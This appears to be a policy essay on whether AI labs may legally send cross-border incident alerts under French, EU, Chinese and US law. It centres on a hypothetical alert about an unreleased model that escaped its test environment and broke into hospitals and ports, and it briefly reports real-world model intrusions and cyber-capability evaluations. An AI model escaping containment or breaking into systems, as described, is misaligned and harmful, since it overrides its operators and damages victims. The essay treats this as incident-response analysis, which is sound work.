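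Those decisions concerned long-term networks and data transfers, which a government cannot fully inspect, so it has to trust its supplier. A warning is easier to check. The German university can search its own logs for the addresses in the alert, and if it finds a login from one of them at 02:40 on 3 March, it no longer matters much whether the sender's government approved the wording. Closing remote login for a night does little harm even if the warning is wrong. Recipients would have much more reason for caution if the alert asked them to install software or send back copies of their files, but a channel could refuse to carry such requests from anyone.

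## The case that blocking statutes stop demands, not warnings

Governments that distrust each other's legal powers have also passed blocking statutes, which limit how far their own companies may cooperate with foreign authorities. These laws arguably protect companies from foreign demands, so they hardly affect a lab that chooses to warn a hospital. A cautious lawyer who found one might still tell the lab in the specimen to send nothing. No court or regulator appears to have applied one to an AI alert, so the argument rests on the wording of the laws and on disputes about other kinds of information.

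### A reaction to American power

France has one of the oldest of these laws. The 1968 version covered only documents about carriage by sea, as the legal blog Conflict of Laws explains, and was a response to American regulators' demands for records from foreign shipping lines. In 1980 the French parliament extended it to economic, commercial, industrial, financial and technical information. *The 1980 French Law on Documents and Information* (1981), a note published by the American Society of International Law, says France was joining a growing number of countries that wanted to end what they saw as "abusive" uses of American law abroad. Britain passed a similar act the same year. The EU followed in 1996 and China in 2021, both mainly in response to sanctions.

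This history supports the narrow view. A company that receives an American subpoena can tell the court that the statute makes obeying a crime at home, and ask it to use mutual legal assistance, the official process for one government to obtain evidence from another. A lab that has decided to warn people does not need this defense. But legislators often write a ban more broadly than the problem that prompted it, as they did with the French statute.

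### France's two bans

A lab in Paris would face two separate bans in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la communication de documents et renseignements* (1980). Article 1 forbids French nationals and residents, and the staff of any organisation established in France, to give foreign public authorities information that could harm France's sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order. The article doesn't mention a request, so it covers information that a lab volunteers.

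Article 1 bis forbids anyone from requesting, seeking or communicating information that would serve as evidence in foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, unless a treaty or other law allows it. A message telling a hospital to close remote login is not evidence in any ordinary sense. But if a German regulator had already opened a case against the lab, sending it the access logs would look very much like supplying evidence, whatever the lab's motive.

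How much of the specimen Article 1 would cover depends on what counts as sensitive. In 2022 the French business federations AFEP and MEDEF and the government's economic security service, SISSE, published the *Guide à usage des entreprises d'identification des données sensibles*. It lists unpublished algorithms, software and parameters among data that might qualify. Under its suggested method, information falls within Article 1 only if the company or its activity is strategic and disclosure would do the company major, lasting harm that could also affect the state. A leading French AI lab would probably count as strategic, so Article 1 might bar it from sharing its account of the internal causes (field 6). But sharing advice to change passwords could not plausibly threaten France's essential economic interests. Article 1 probably wouldn't cover the Brazilian hospital's logs either, though it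 probably would cover a French port's.

The guide somewhat supports the narrow view, because it describes Article 1 as protecting against disclosure to a foreign authority that has asked for information. But the guide has no legal force, and a criminal court would start from the statute, which contains no requirement that the authority has asked.

The approval procedure is also designed for companies that have received a request. Since 2022 a company that receives a foreign demand has had to report it to SISSE, which consults the relevant ministries and gives a non-binding opinion on whether the statute applies. Debevoise's *French Blocking Statute* (2022) lists what the company must file, including its ownership chart, its main competitors, the reasons for the foreign request and its correspondence with the requester. The authorities then have a month to reply. A lab sending an unsolicited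 alert has no request to explain and no correspondence to attach, but Article 1 still applies to it.

According to Skadden's (2024) summary of a discussion in Paris in November 2023, SISSE's head, Joffrey Célestin-Urbain, said companies had so far waited an average of 17 days for an opinion. Questions about Article 1 bis took five days, but those about Article 1, the ban more likely to affect an alert, took almost a month. The guide promises a faster answer in a proven emergency but does not specify how fast. At the same event Puneet Kakkar, the US Justice Department's attaché in Paris, pointed out that ransomware and terrorist threats need a rapid response, and that filtering data to comply with the statute can slow it down. His examples are probably the closest anyone in the French debate has come to discussing an AI alert.

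Prosecutors have rarely used the law. In its one well-known conviction, the courts fined a French lawyer €10,000 for seeking information for use in Californian proceedings. Hausfeld's *Document production under the lens*, written soon after the 2022 reform, describes this as the only time French courts had enforced the statute. The lawyer had made private inquiries, so the case shows that a breach doesn't require a foreign court order. But he was seeking information for a lawsuit, which is very different from sending a safety warning.

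Norton Rose Fulbright gives the maximum penalties as six months in prison and a fine of €18,000 for an individual, or a fine of €90,000 for a company. SISSE says that it reports every breach it finds to prosecutors, and that a lack of publicised cases does not mean there are none. The fine would not trouble a large lab, but an engineer who sent the information might worry about prison.

Two limits in the French statute could help designers of an alert channel. Article 1 covers disclosures to foreign public authorities, so a private association in Geneva that did not act for a government would probably fall outside it. Both bans are also subject to treaties. If France signed an agreement that provided for AI alerts, a Paris lab could rely on it instead of asking SISSE what the statute means.

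### European rules and the access logs

EU law mostly affects field 4 (victims and logs), which combines account names and network addresses with technical records. Four sets of rules might seem relevant to a lab in Munich that wanted to send this data abroad, and they work quite differently.

Regulation 2271/96, usually called the EU blocking statute, forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, chiefly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In the leading case, Telekom Deutschland cancelled its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, after the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2021 that the ban applies even without an order from an American authority. If the evidence suggests that a company cancelled because of the sanctions, the company may have to prove that it had another reason.

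*Bank Melli* therefore contradicts the simple claim that a blocking statute applies only when there is a demand. The ruling matters little for the lab, however, because a company breaches the regulation only if it is complying with a listed law, and no listed law concerns AI incidents. Sending the logs to Brazil would not be a breach. The lab might come closer to one if it left an Iranian hospital off the list of recipients because of American sanctions, since the ban also covers deliberate omissions.

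Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does apply only to foreign demands for data. A foreign court judgment or official decision ordering a company to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) apply the article to official requests from any foreign public authority, including bank supervisors and medicines regulators, even if the company could refuse without penalty. Article 48 therefore does not apply to an alert that nobody asked for.

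Even so, the rest of the GDPR applies. According to the guidelines, a company that sends personal data outside the EU, or to an international organisation, needs both a legal basis for using the data and a separate ground for the transfer. The lab could probably use its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, since the GDPR's preamble recognises network security as one, but it would have to weigh them against the interests of the people whose data is in the logs.

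The transfer is harder to justify if the EU has not approved the recipient's data protection and the lab has no suitable agreement with the recipient. The lab would then need one of the exceptions in Article 49, such as important reasons of public interest. The board interprets these exceptions strictly and considers them mainly suitable for occasional transfers. One alert after a serious incident is occasional, but a channel that received logs automatically every night would need a permanent arrangement. The simplest precaution is to remove account names from the general alert and send each victim only the names of its own accounts.

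The Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data, deals with the technical records. Article 32, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 7 (Art. 32)*, requires providers of data processing services, mostly cloud companies, to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with EU or national law. The article also covers "international" governmental access, which could include a channel run by an intergovernmental body. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, helps providers that receive foreign requests get opinions from the right national bodies, according to its *International governmental access to data*.

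Keeping its logs on rented servers does not make the lab such a provider, but the company that rents them out is one. The general duty in Article 32(1) doesn't depend on a request, so a cloud company that found the escaped model in a customer's records could not assume it was free to volunteer them. It would have to check whether disclosure broke another rule, such as one on trade secrets. In practice, the Munich lab would mainly have to follow the GDPR's ordinary transfer rules, and its cloud host would have to follow both those and the Data Act. If the lab had an office in Paris, French law would also apply, because Germany and Brazil are both foreign to France.

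### China's rules against foreign measures

Apart from the approval rule in Article 36 of the Data Security Law, China has three main laws of this kind. The Commerce Ministry's 2021 rules address foreign measures that improperly restrict Chinese companies' trade with third countries, as Paul Hastings explains. In May 2026 the ministry relied partly on these rules to forbid compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids people to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. A lab that tells a Brazilian hospital about an intrusion is neither complying with a foreign trade restriction nor helping to carry out a discriminatory measure.

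The State Council's regulation of April 2026 on improper foreign jurisdiction is more relevant, because officials have used it against demands for information. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* includes an English translation. The Ministry of Justice and other departments first decide whether a foreign state's measure is improper, considering international law, the measure's connection with that state, and the harm to China or its citizens. Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. A Chinese company that has no choice but to comply can apply for an exemption, but the regulation sets no deadline for an answer.

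The ministry has used this power twice, both times against EU investigations into foreign subsidies. In May it barred help with the EU's inquiry into Nuctech, which makes security scanners. In August it did the same for the inquiry into JD.com, an online retailer that wanted to buy the German company Ceconomy. The ministry evidently applied the regulation even though the EU is not a state. According to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026), the Commerce Ministry complained that the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it irrelevant. Both cases fit the narrow view well, because the EU had asked for information and China objected to how much it wanted and where the data was.

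Two other articles could still affect a volunteered warning. One is Article 8, which lets the authorities list foreign organisations as malicious entities if they promote or take part in an improper measure, and then forbid people in China to give them data. If an alert channel passed a Chinese lab's report to a regulator that used it in an investigation, officials might consider listing the channel. They could then forbid Chinese labs to send it even harmless alerts. This is an inference from the text, and nothing suggests that Beijing has considered such a listing.

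Article 19 leaves data security and export controls to the laws that already govern them. A lab whose warning falls outside the regulation must therefore still deal with Article 36, which probably covers data that a firm volunteers. This is the narrow view's weakest point for a Chinese lab. Even if the view is right about the other three laws, a lab that relies on it could still violate Article 36.

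### When an American court orders disclosure anyway

Companies that invoke a blocking statute do not always succeed. In the leading American case, *Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured when a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa sued the manufacturers and asked for documents. The manufacturers replied that French law forbade them to comply and that the request should go through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that a foreign blocking statute does not remove an American judge's power to order production. In deciding whether to do so, judges should consider comity, or respect for other countries' laws and interests, and the Court pointed to five factors.

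Suppose the Brazilian hospital group's American insurer sues the Paris lab in California and asks for its access logs.

| Factor | How it might apply to the logs |
|---|---|
| Importance of the information to the case | Favours disclosure, because the logs show what the model did |
| How specific the request is | Favours disclosure if the insurer wants one night's logs, but not if it wants all the lab's security records |
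| Whether the information originated in the United States | Favours the lab, which created and kept the logs in France |
| Other ways to get the information | Favours the lab if the Hague Convention would work, though a judge may think it too slow |
| The interests of each country | America's interest in a fair trial against France's in protecting sensitive information; judges often give this factor the most weight |

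The alert could make the second factor worse for the lab. It gives the time of the incident and names the systems involved, so the insurer knows exactly which records to request. A lab's lawyers might therefore want to delay even a lawful warning, although the same logs would exist if the lab stayed silent.

The foreign statute has lost in most later cases. Rouhette, in *The French Blocking Statute and Cross-Border Discovery*, writes that American courts have mainly declined to follow the Hague Convention and have allowed the parties to use broader American procedures. *Court-Ordered Law Breaking*, a 2015 survey by the American lawyer Geoffrey Sant, concluded that courts were increasingly ordering people to violate foreign law. SISSE's figures are more favourable to France. Célestin-Urbain reported that companies that had received an opinion, and the foreign parties who saw it, respected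 the French statute in 95 percent of cases. Both accounts can be right, because many companies and opponents settle the matter before a judge has to decide, and published rulings come from the disputes they couldn't settle. For the same reason, neither account gives a reliable rate for all cases.

### A lab caught between Brussels and Beijing

The EU's dispute with Nuctech gives a good idea of what would happen if one state ordered an AI lab to report and another forbade it. In April 2024, European Commission inspectors visited Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands and demanded access to staff mailboxes stored on servers in China. A&O Shearman says Nuctech resisted by citing four provisions of Chinese law, including Article 36, which it said restricted the transfer and could expose it to criminal penalties.

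The EU courts refused to suspend the demand while they considered the case. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice treated possible Chinese fines as a financial loss, and found the threat of business suspension or prosecution too uncertain or poorly supported. At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech told the judges that it had handed over information "under duress" despite the risk under Chinese law, according to MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*. China issued its formal ban a month later, two years after the inspection. By mid-June, the EU's General Court had not ruled on whether the original demand was lawful.

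Suppose a Beijing lab sells its model in Europe through a subsidiary in Dublin. The model breaks into computer systems at a German university and a Dutch port, causing enough damage to count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents without undue delay, so the Dublin office sends Brussels the time of the incident, a short description of the behaviour and the protective steps. Article 36 may already be a problem because the information came from records in Beijing, but the 2026 regulation is not, because the Ministry of Justice has made no announcement about this reporting duty.

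A few days later the Commission asks for the complete logs and an explanation of why the containment software failed. The Dublin staff can open both files on the Beijing server, so the Commission argues, as it did with Nuctech, that they must hand them over. The Chinese ministry then declares the demand improper. If the lab complies, it could be ordered to stop, and defying that order could bring fines and restrictions on sending data abroad. A Chinese customer named in the logs could also sue it for damages. If the lab refuses, the Commission can fine it. The lab could apply to Beijing for an exemption, but it might get no answer. It could also ask a European court for more time, but Nuctech failed to get a suspension.

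The lab would probably obey whichever government could hurt it more. For a company with its engineers and most of its customers in China, that is likely to be Beijing. The Commission might still manage without the files, because a regulator examining subsidies can draw conclusions from other records. The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com’s takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the takeover in November, subject to conditions, less than three months after China's ban. But engineers trying to find out whether a model is still inside a port's network have far fewer substitutes for the developer's logs.

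Demands and warnings are harder to separate once a law requires labs to report incidents, because a warning to the regulator is then also an act of compliance, and a government that objects to the law can forbid it. Follow-up questions create a similar problem. If an official at the UK AI Security Institute responds to a Paris lab's voluntary alert by asking which addresses the model used, the lab has received a foreign request, and French law may require it to notify the authorities before it answers. A lab could reduce this risk by sending victims everything they urgently need directly, in the first message, before any regulator asks. A warning to the hospital in Brazil doesn't comply with a foreign order, because the hospital can't compel the lab to tell it anything.

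## The case that a short warning is already lawful

A lab may not need anyone's permission to warn a hospital. The hospital has to know that something happened, roughly how the model got in and what to switch off, and little of that resembles the information that export-control and data laws restrict. No lawyer or organisation appears to have argued this for AI alerts, so the case rests on the rules themselves and official guidance about them. The American guidance is unusually helpful because network defenders had a very similar argument with the US government in 2015. Chinese rules support the case less well.

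### How network defenders won an exemption

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries, not including China, that agree on common lists of sensitive goods to control. In 2013 they added tools for breaking into computers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) recounts. The new entries restricted the technology for developing intrusion software and the equipment and software that command and deliver it, but not the intrusion software itself.

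The control on technology worried defenders most, because explaining to a colleague abroad how an attack works often requires explaining how to build it. If an American analyst had found new attack code on a Brazilian hospital's network, she might have needed a licence before going through it with the hospital's staff.

In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule to bring the controls into American law, and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, and would require licences for legitimate security work. Many also warned that the control on technology could cripple research. BIS dropped the draft, and in 2016 and 2017 the United States renegotiated the text with the other Wassenaar members.

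In December 2017, the members published changes that limited the equipment and software entries more closely to tools for controlling an attack and exempted ordinary software updates. They also excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS issued a rule with the new wording in October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). Governments had therefore accepted that an export control should not impede a warning, which is an encouraging precedent for AI alerts. But they took four years to correct the control, and the United States took more than four more to adopt the correction.

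The American rule defines cyber incident response as sharing "necessary" information about a cybersecurity incident with the people or bodies in charge of carrying out or "coordinating remediation", so that they can deal with it. It defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to parties with the same responsibility, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.

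Whether an alert channel qualifies depends on the words "coordinating remediation". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) lists network administrators, computer emergency teams, software developers and cybersecurity standards organisations among those that may qualify. A channel that told victims what to fix and checked that they did would look much like an emergency team. One that only filed reports for later study probably would not qualify, so the channel's founders should write the coordinating role into its rules.

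The exclusion for technology applies to any recipient, even a foreign government, but the rules for tools are stricter. A separate licence exception lets companies send controlled hacking tools to most recipients for incident response, but generally not to the governments of countries that Washington regards as security risks, including China. The current text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps these limits even during an incident. A "government end user" can be an international governmental organisation, but it must also be "of" one of the listed countries, and it is unclear whether a body that has China as a member would count. In one of the BIS FAQs, an American expert plans to train a company's security staff in such a country, and a few local officials will attend. BIS says the expert needs a licence. A lab could likewise need one to send a captured tool to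 a channel that has Chinese officials on loan.

Most alerts would not need the exclusion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the 2021 controls do not apply to describing attackers' tactics, naming products believed to contain a flaw, or telling the owners of a network that someone may have broken in. BIS also does not treat attack code as a controlled cybersecurity item, although military code may fall under separate rules. A researcher can therefore privately send a foreign software company working code that exploits its product. The specimen's logs (field 4) are thus much safer to send than a reader might assume from the phrase "intrusion software".

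Some commenters on the 2021 rule still thought the two definitions were too narrow. They pointed out that researchers share information to prevent incidents as well as to respond to them, and that some of that information is useful without being "necessary". One warned that people would have to check a foreign researcher's government ties before talking to them. BIS conceded that this would sometimes be true. It kept the definitions because it believed that most of the activities in question fell outside the controls, and it promised to explain this in the FAQs. That answer gives a lab some reassurance, but the lab would be relying on guidance that BIS can rewrite without consulting anyone.

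### AI incidents that are not cyber incidents

The specimen alert easily fits the definition of cyber incident response because the model broke into computers, but many AI incidents would not. For example, a medical model might begin recommending dangerous doses in several hospitals. The 2021 rule added no definition of "cybersecurity incident", but few people would use the phrase for a dosing error. The lab would not need the exclusion anyway, because a list of wrong doses doesn't explain how to develop intrusion software.

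It is less clear whether the American exclusion covers a way around a model's safeguards. One of BIS's answers describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a vendor's software or hardware, and a bypass arguably is one. AI researchers tend to use broader terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for reporting problems with AI systems, and it defines a "flaw" as any condition that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone meant harm. A channel that adopted this definition would receive some reports that the exclusion doesn't cover.

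The gap matters when a report has to include another kind of controlled information. If a model had given someone instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen, any licence requirement would come from a different entry on the control list, and the exclusion would not apply. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers computer technology. Read literally, it applies to the whole of two paragraphs on the control list, one of which also covers technology for certain high-performance computers. A lab might therefore be able to explain how it ran such a machine if responders needed to know. However, BIS's guidance discusses only hacking tools, and the 2021 rule has no such exclusion in the separate entries for chips.

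Information that qualifies for the exclusion also remains subject to the export rules. BIS says it would likely fall into EAR99, the category for items that no specific entry covers. EAR99 information usually needs no licence, but sanctions still apply to it, and Commerce could send a lab an is-informed letter about it.

### Published information and research

Publication gives stronger protection. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), unclassified technology is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. A post on an open website is enough. Commerce's power to send letters under section 744.22(b) covers items subject to the EAR, so as written it should not reach information that a lab has already published. The reader's nationality does not matter either, because no controlled technology is being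 released.

A members-only mailing list would not count as publication, and neither would a report marked confidential. This is a problem for an alert channel, since firms are likely to want confidentiality for the details they find hardest to share. A lab can send a manuscript to foreign editors or reviewers before it appears, as long as it intends the information to become public if the manuscript is accepted, but that rule was clearly meant for journals and conferences.

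A related exclusion covers fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research that is ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. A university team studying why models escape from test environments would usually qualify. A company's account of its own training method usually wouldn't, because results become subject to the EAR once the company decides to keep them proprietary. A lab that wants to discuss its analysis with foreign experts before publication should decide early which parts it will publish. It can still voluntarily submit the work to the US government for review, as long as it then releases the work in line with that review.

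### The specimen, field by field

The table applies these rules to two labs, one in California and one in Hangzhou, China, where DeepSeek is based. It assumes each lab sends the specimen to a private association in Geneva that coordinates repairs and has no power to punish. The Chinese verdicts are based on the laws on important data, state secrets and foreign law enforcement discussed earlier. All the verdicts are inferences from the rules, since no regulator has ruled on such a message.

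| Field | California | Rule responsible and confidence | Hangzhou | Rule responsible and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident | Free | EAR: it does not explain how to build or run a controlled item. High | Free | Data Security Law, Article 36: the ban names only foreign judicial and law-enforcement bodies. Medium |
| 2. Source | Free | The same. High | Free | The same, unless the model runs inside a state body. Medium |
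| 3. Behaviour | Free | BIS guidance on describing attackers' tactics. High if the account is general | Free | Important-data rules: Beijing's list restricts incident reports for self-driving cars, but has no similar entry for AI models. Medium |
| 4. Victims and logs | Free, but unclear for any hacking tools in the logs | Incident-response exclusion; licence exception for tools. Medium | Unclear; needs approval if a victim is a Chinese port | Security assessment for important data. Medium |
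| 5. Trigger | Free | BIS guidance and the vulnerability-disclosure exclusion. High if the account is general | Unclear | Cybersecurity Law, Article 28, and the separate regime for software flaws. Low |
| 6. Internal causes | Unclear | EAR: depends on whether the account explains a controlled item, such as a restricted chip. Low | Needs approval | Important-data rules: Beijing's list names source code and test data, though a note may narrow it. Low to medium |
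| 7. Protective steps | Free | BIS guidance on alerting network owners. High | Free | Important-data rules: Beijing's list does not name such advice. Medium |

No field is barred outright unless it contains classified material in the United States or a state secret in China. This is more certain for California, mainly because BIS has answered many of these questions in writing. For Hangzhou, "free" means only that no published rule clearly restricts the field, and Chinese officials have not confirmed that reading.

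The recipient matters much more for the Hangzhou lab than for the Californian one. If the Hangzhou lab sent the same message to a German regulator with the power to fine it, Article 36 would probably require approval for all seven fields, even the time of the incident. The Californian lab's verdicts would hardly change, because the exclusion for technology applies to governments too.

Field 6 is the hardest to settle for California. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use an item, whereas the statute says "necessary". On either wording, an account of a training run is controlled only if it explains something on the control list, and BIS has not published an entry for AI models themselves, though it could do so fairly easily. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could put models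 with those features in 0Y521, a holding category on the list. Field 6 might then change from "unclear" to "needs approval", but the advice to close remote login would still not need it.

### What the free fields are worth

If the Hangzhou lab sent only its free fields, the message would read roughly like this:

> A serious incident began at 02:10 UTC on 3 March and may be continuing. An unreleased AI model from this lab left its test environment, searched the internet for remote-login services and entered those it could open. It gained unauthorised access in three countries. No injuries are known. Recipients should close remote login from outside, change passwords, block the listed addresses and search for the listed signs of entry.

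A hospital could act on this warning within the hour. Its staff would not learn that the model reused leaked passwords, but they would know to change passwords, which is most of what they need. The instruction to change passwords could still cause trouble for the lab, because a strict official could object that it (field 7) reveals the password reuse (field 5).

The listed addresses are the most valuable part of the message, because a recipient that distrusts the sender's government can check them against its own records. But the lab took the addresses from its logs, so a cautious lawyer might treat them as part of field 4 and remove them. The university in Germany would then have no quick way to check an alarming message from a foreign company.

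AI flaw reports suggest that short messages can be useful. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems, whose forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Submitters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted more detail. The proposed common form requires only six fields. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it. None of that is a trade secret, and the first two items are in the specimen's field 2. However, those reports mostly go to the company that built the model, which already knows how it works. An alert goes from the company to people who do not have that knowledge.

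Recipients who need to do more than protect themselves will want the details in fields 5 and 6. Another AI lab would want to know whether its own test environment has the same weakness. The general wording of field 5 would be enough for it to start looking for unintended routes to the internet, and it could wait a few weeks for a full explanation. But if a copy of the model is still running on the university's computers, the people trying to stop it may need to know how the lab's software starts new copies and which accounts they use. That information is probably in field 6, so the Hangzhou lab would have to ask permission to send it when it was most urgent. A company can prepare by writing shutdown instructions for its models in a separate document, without source code or training details.

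A vague alert can also do harm. A hospital that cuts off remote login may lock out doctors who are on call at home, and it will be less willing to do so again if the first warning came to nothing. Public reaction is harder to control. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, much of the media coverage said they had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski think that description is unhelpful because it draws attention away from human decisions, including running the models with reduced safeguards in an environment that was not properly isolated. Those decisions belong partly in field 6. A lab that leaves them out may encourage the more frightening interpretation. It also avoids admitting its own mistakes, and it could use legal caution as an excuse for the omission.

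### Telling everyone instead

A Californian lab that is unsure whether it may send a private report can publish one instead. In its public account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI named the victim and disclosed that the models had obtained credentials and found a previously unknown software flaw. Those disclosures cover much of fields 1, 3 and 5 in the specimen. Earlier, in November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a group that it linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company had detected the campaign in September, so these cases are better evidence that labs can publish such facts than that they can publish them quickly.

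The trigger and the logs are unsuitable for publication, but the lab could split the message. It could post fields 1, 3 and 7 on its website and privately send each victim its own logs. The channel would then draw attention to the public notice, confirm that it was genuine and translate it, without ever having to hold controlled information.

The Hangzhou lab gains less from publishing, because a web page that people abroad can open still counts as a data export, and the rules on publicising attacks and vulnerabilities also apply. In practice, Chinese labs publish a great deal about their models. In its release notes for Kimi K3, Beijing-based Moonshot AI warned that the model might make unexpected decisions for users when instructions were ambiguous, and advised them to set explicit limits on its behaviour. Moonshot thus published a brief version of the information in fields 3 and 7 worldwide.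 But this was a planned product notice and did not report that anyone had been hurt.

### Models that outsiders can test

Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights. Outsiders can run and study an open-weight model without the developer's help, so some of the information in field 6 matters less. American and British officials have done this with several open-weight Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V3.1 and later Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released in November 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

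Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

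The other test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines and no defenders. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two strongest finished in six and seven attempts out of ten. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results don't show how those models perform for customers.

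The published assessment is a useful warning for a hospital's security staff. It describes what the model can do, how serious that is and whether the safeguards work. It came from two governments outside China and mentions no report from Moonshot. The institutes did not need a Chinese official's permission to publish their own findings.

Kimi K3 is an imperfect example of open-weight testing, because the assessment came out before the planned release of the weights on 27 July. The institutes relied on access that someone else controlled, and the way the model was hosted meant they could run only a selection of their tests. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so others could run the model on their own machines. The UK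 AISI had said that after the release it would test Kimi K3 again in the same way as the other open models.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing alone does not show that the assessment influenced Moonshot, which may have been responding to wider worries about AI-driven attacks. Moonshot cannot recall the copies of the original Kimi K3 that other people already have.

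Open weights would not have helped much with the specimen. Its model is unreleased, so nobody outside the lab has a copy to test. Even with a copy, a tester in London could learn that the model was able to break into a port, but not that it had entered a particular port at 02:40 on 3 March. Only the lab and the port have records of that. Outside testing can replace part of the explanation in field 6 and can reveal a dangerous model before an incident, but it cannot replace fields 1 and 4.

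### Secrecy after the event

However carefully the Hangzhou lab edits its message, it might learn a week later that officials regard the fields it sent as important data or a state secret, even if no published rule restricted them that night. Cory's warning about regulators who designate data as important after the fact applies even to a message this short. The 2024 provision on declaring important data would give the lab only a partial defence, because firms are also expected to identify such data themselves and the provision does not cover state secrets.

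An American lab is better protected on this point. An is-informed letter that arrives on Tuesday should not make a warning sent on Monday a violation, though it could still prevent the lab from sending a fuller report on Wednesday.

Removing technical detail reduces the risk in China only if officials care about that detail. They might be more concerned that a Chinese company had told foreigners its model had broken into a hospital. Field 1 would disclose the break-in, and the lab cannot leave that field out.

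## Do firms report when the law is unclear? Evidence from software flaws

A lab that cannot predict how officials will classify its warning has to decide whether to send it anyway. People who find software flaws have faced a similar decision for years. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in code that lets an attacker do something the designers did not intend, so news of one is urgent, technical and useful to attackers. Normally the finder tells the product's maker in private, the maker writes a fix, and everyone else learns of the flaw afterwards.

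People who find software flaws can get into legal trouble even in countries that want the flaws reported. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, mentions a German researcher who was investigated after finding flaws in a political campaign's app, and a reporter whom Missouri threatened with legal action for discovering that a state website exposed social security numbers. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not charge researchers who act in good faith. By then China had detailed rules on who must and must not be told about a flaw.

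### China's rules on software flaws

The Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021, the same day as the Data Security Law. Under Article 7, a company that supplies network products, including software, must report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report covers the product's name and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do. If the flaw is in a component from another company, the supplier must tell that company immediately. The article does not require anyone to tell the ministry first or wait for its reply.

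Specialists disagree about who has to report. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) applies the two-day duty only to suppliers, which matches the regulation's text. But Yin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that companies operating networks must also report within two days, and *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) extends the duty to flaws in products that a company merely uses. An AI lab both supplies a model and operates a network, so its lawyers would probably assume the duty applies.

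Article 9 bars organisations and individuals that look for or collect flaws from giving undisclosed ones to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) emphasised this exception, saying the rules explicitly support reporting flaws directly to makers, including foreign ones.

That exception would not cover an alert channel, because a channel makes no products. Suppose the model in the specimen had entered the Brazilian hospital through an unknown flaw in remote-login software from a company in Texas. The table applies the rules to a Beijing lab that discovers this before the Texan company has a fix. No Chinese authority appears to have applied the rules to an AI incident, so the results are inferences from the rules' text.

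| Recipient | May the lab describe the flaw? | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry | Yes. The rules encourage it, and on the wider readings require it within two days | 7 and 10 |
| The software company in Texas | Yes, and the rules encourage it | 6 and 9 |
| The hospital in Brazil | No | 9 |
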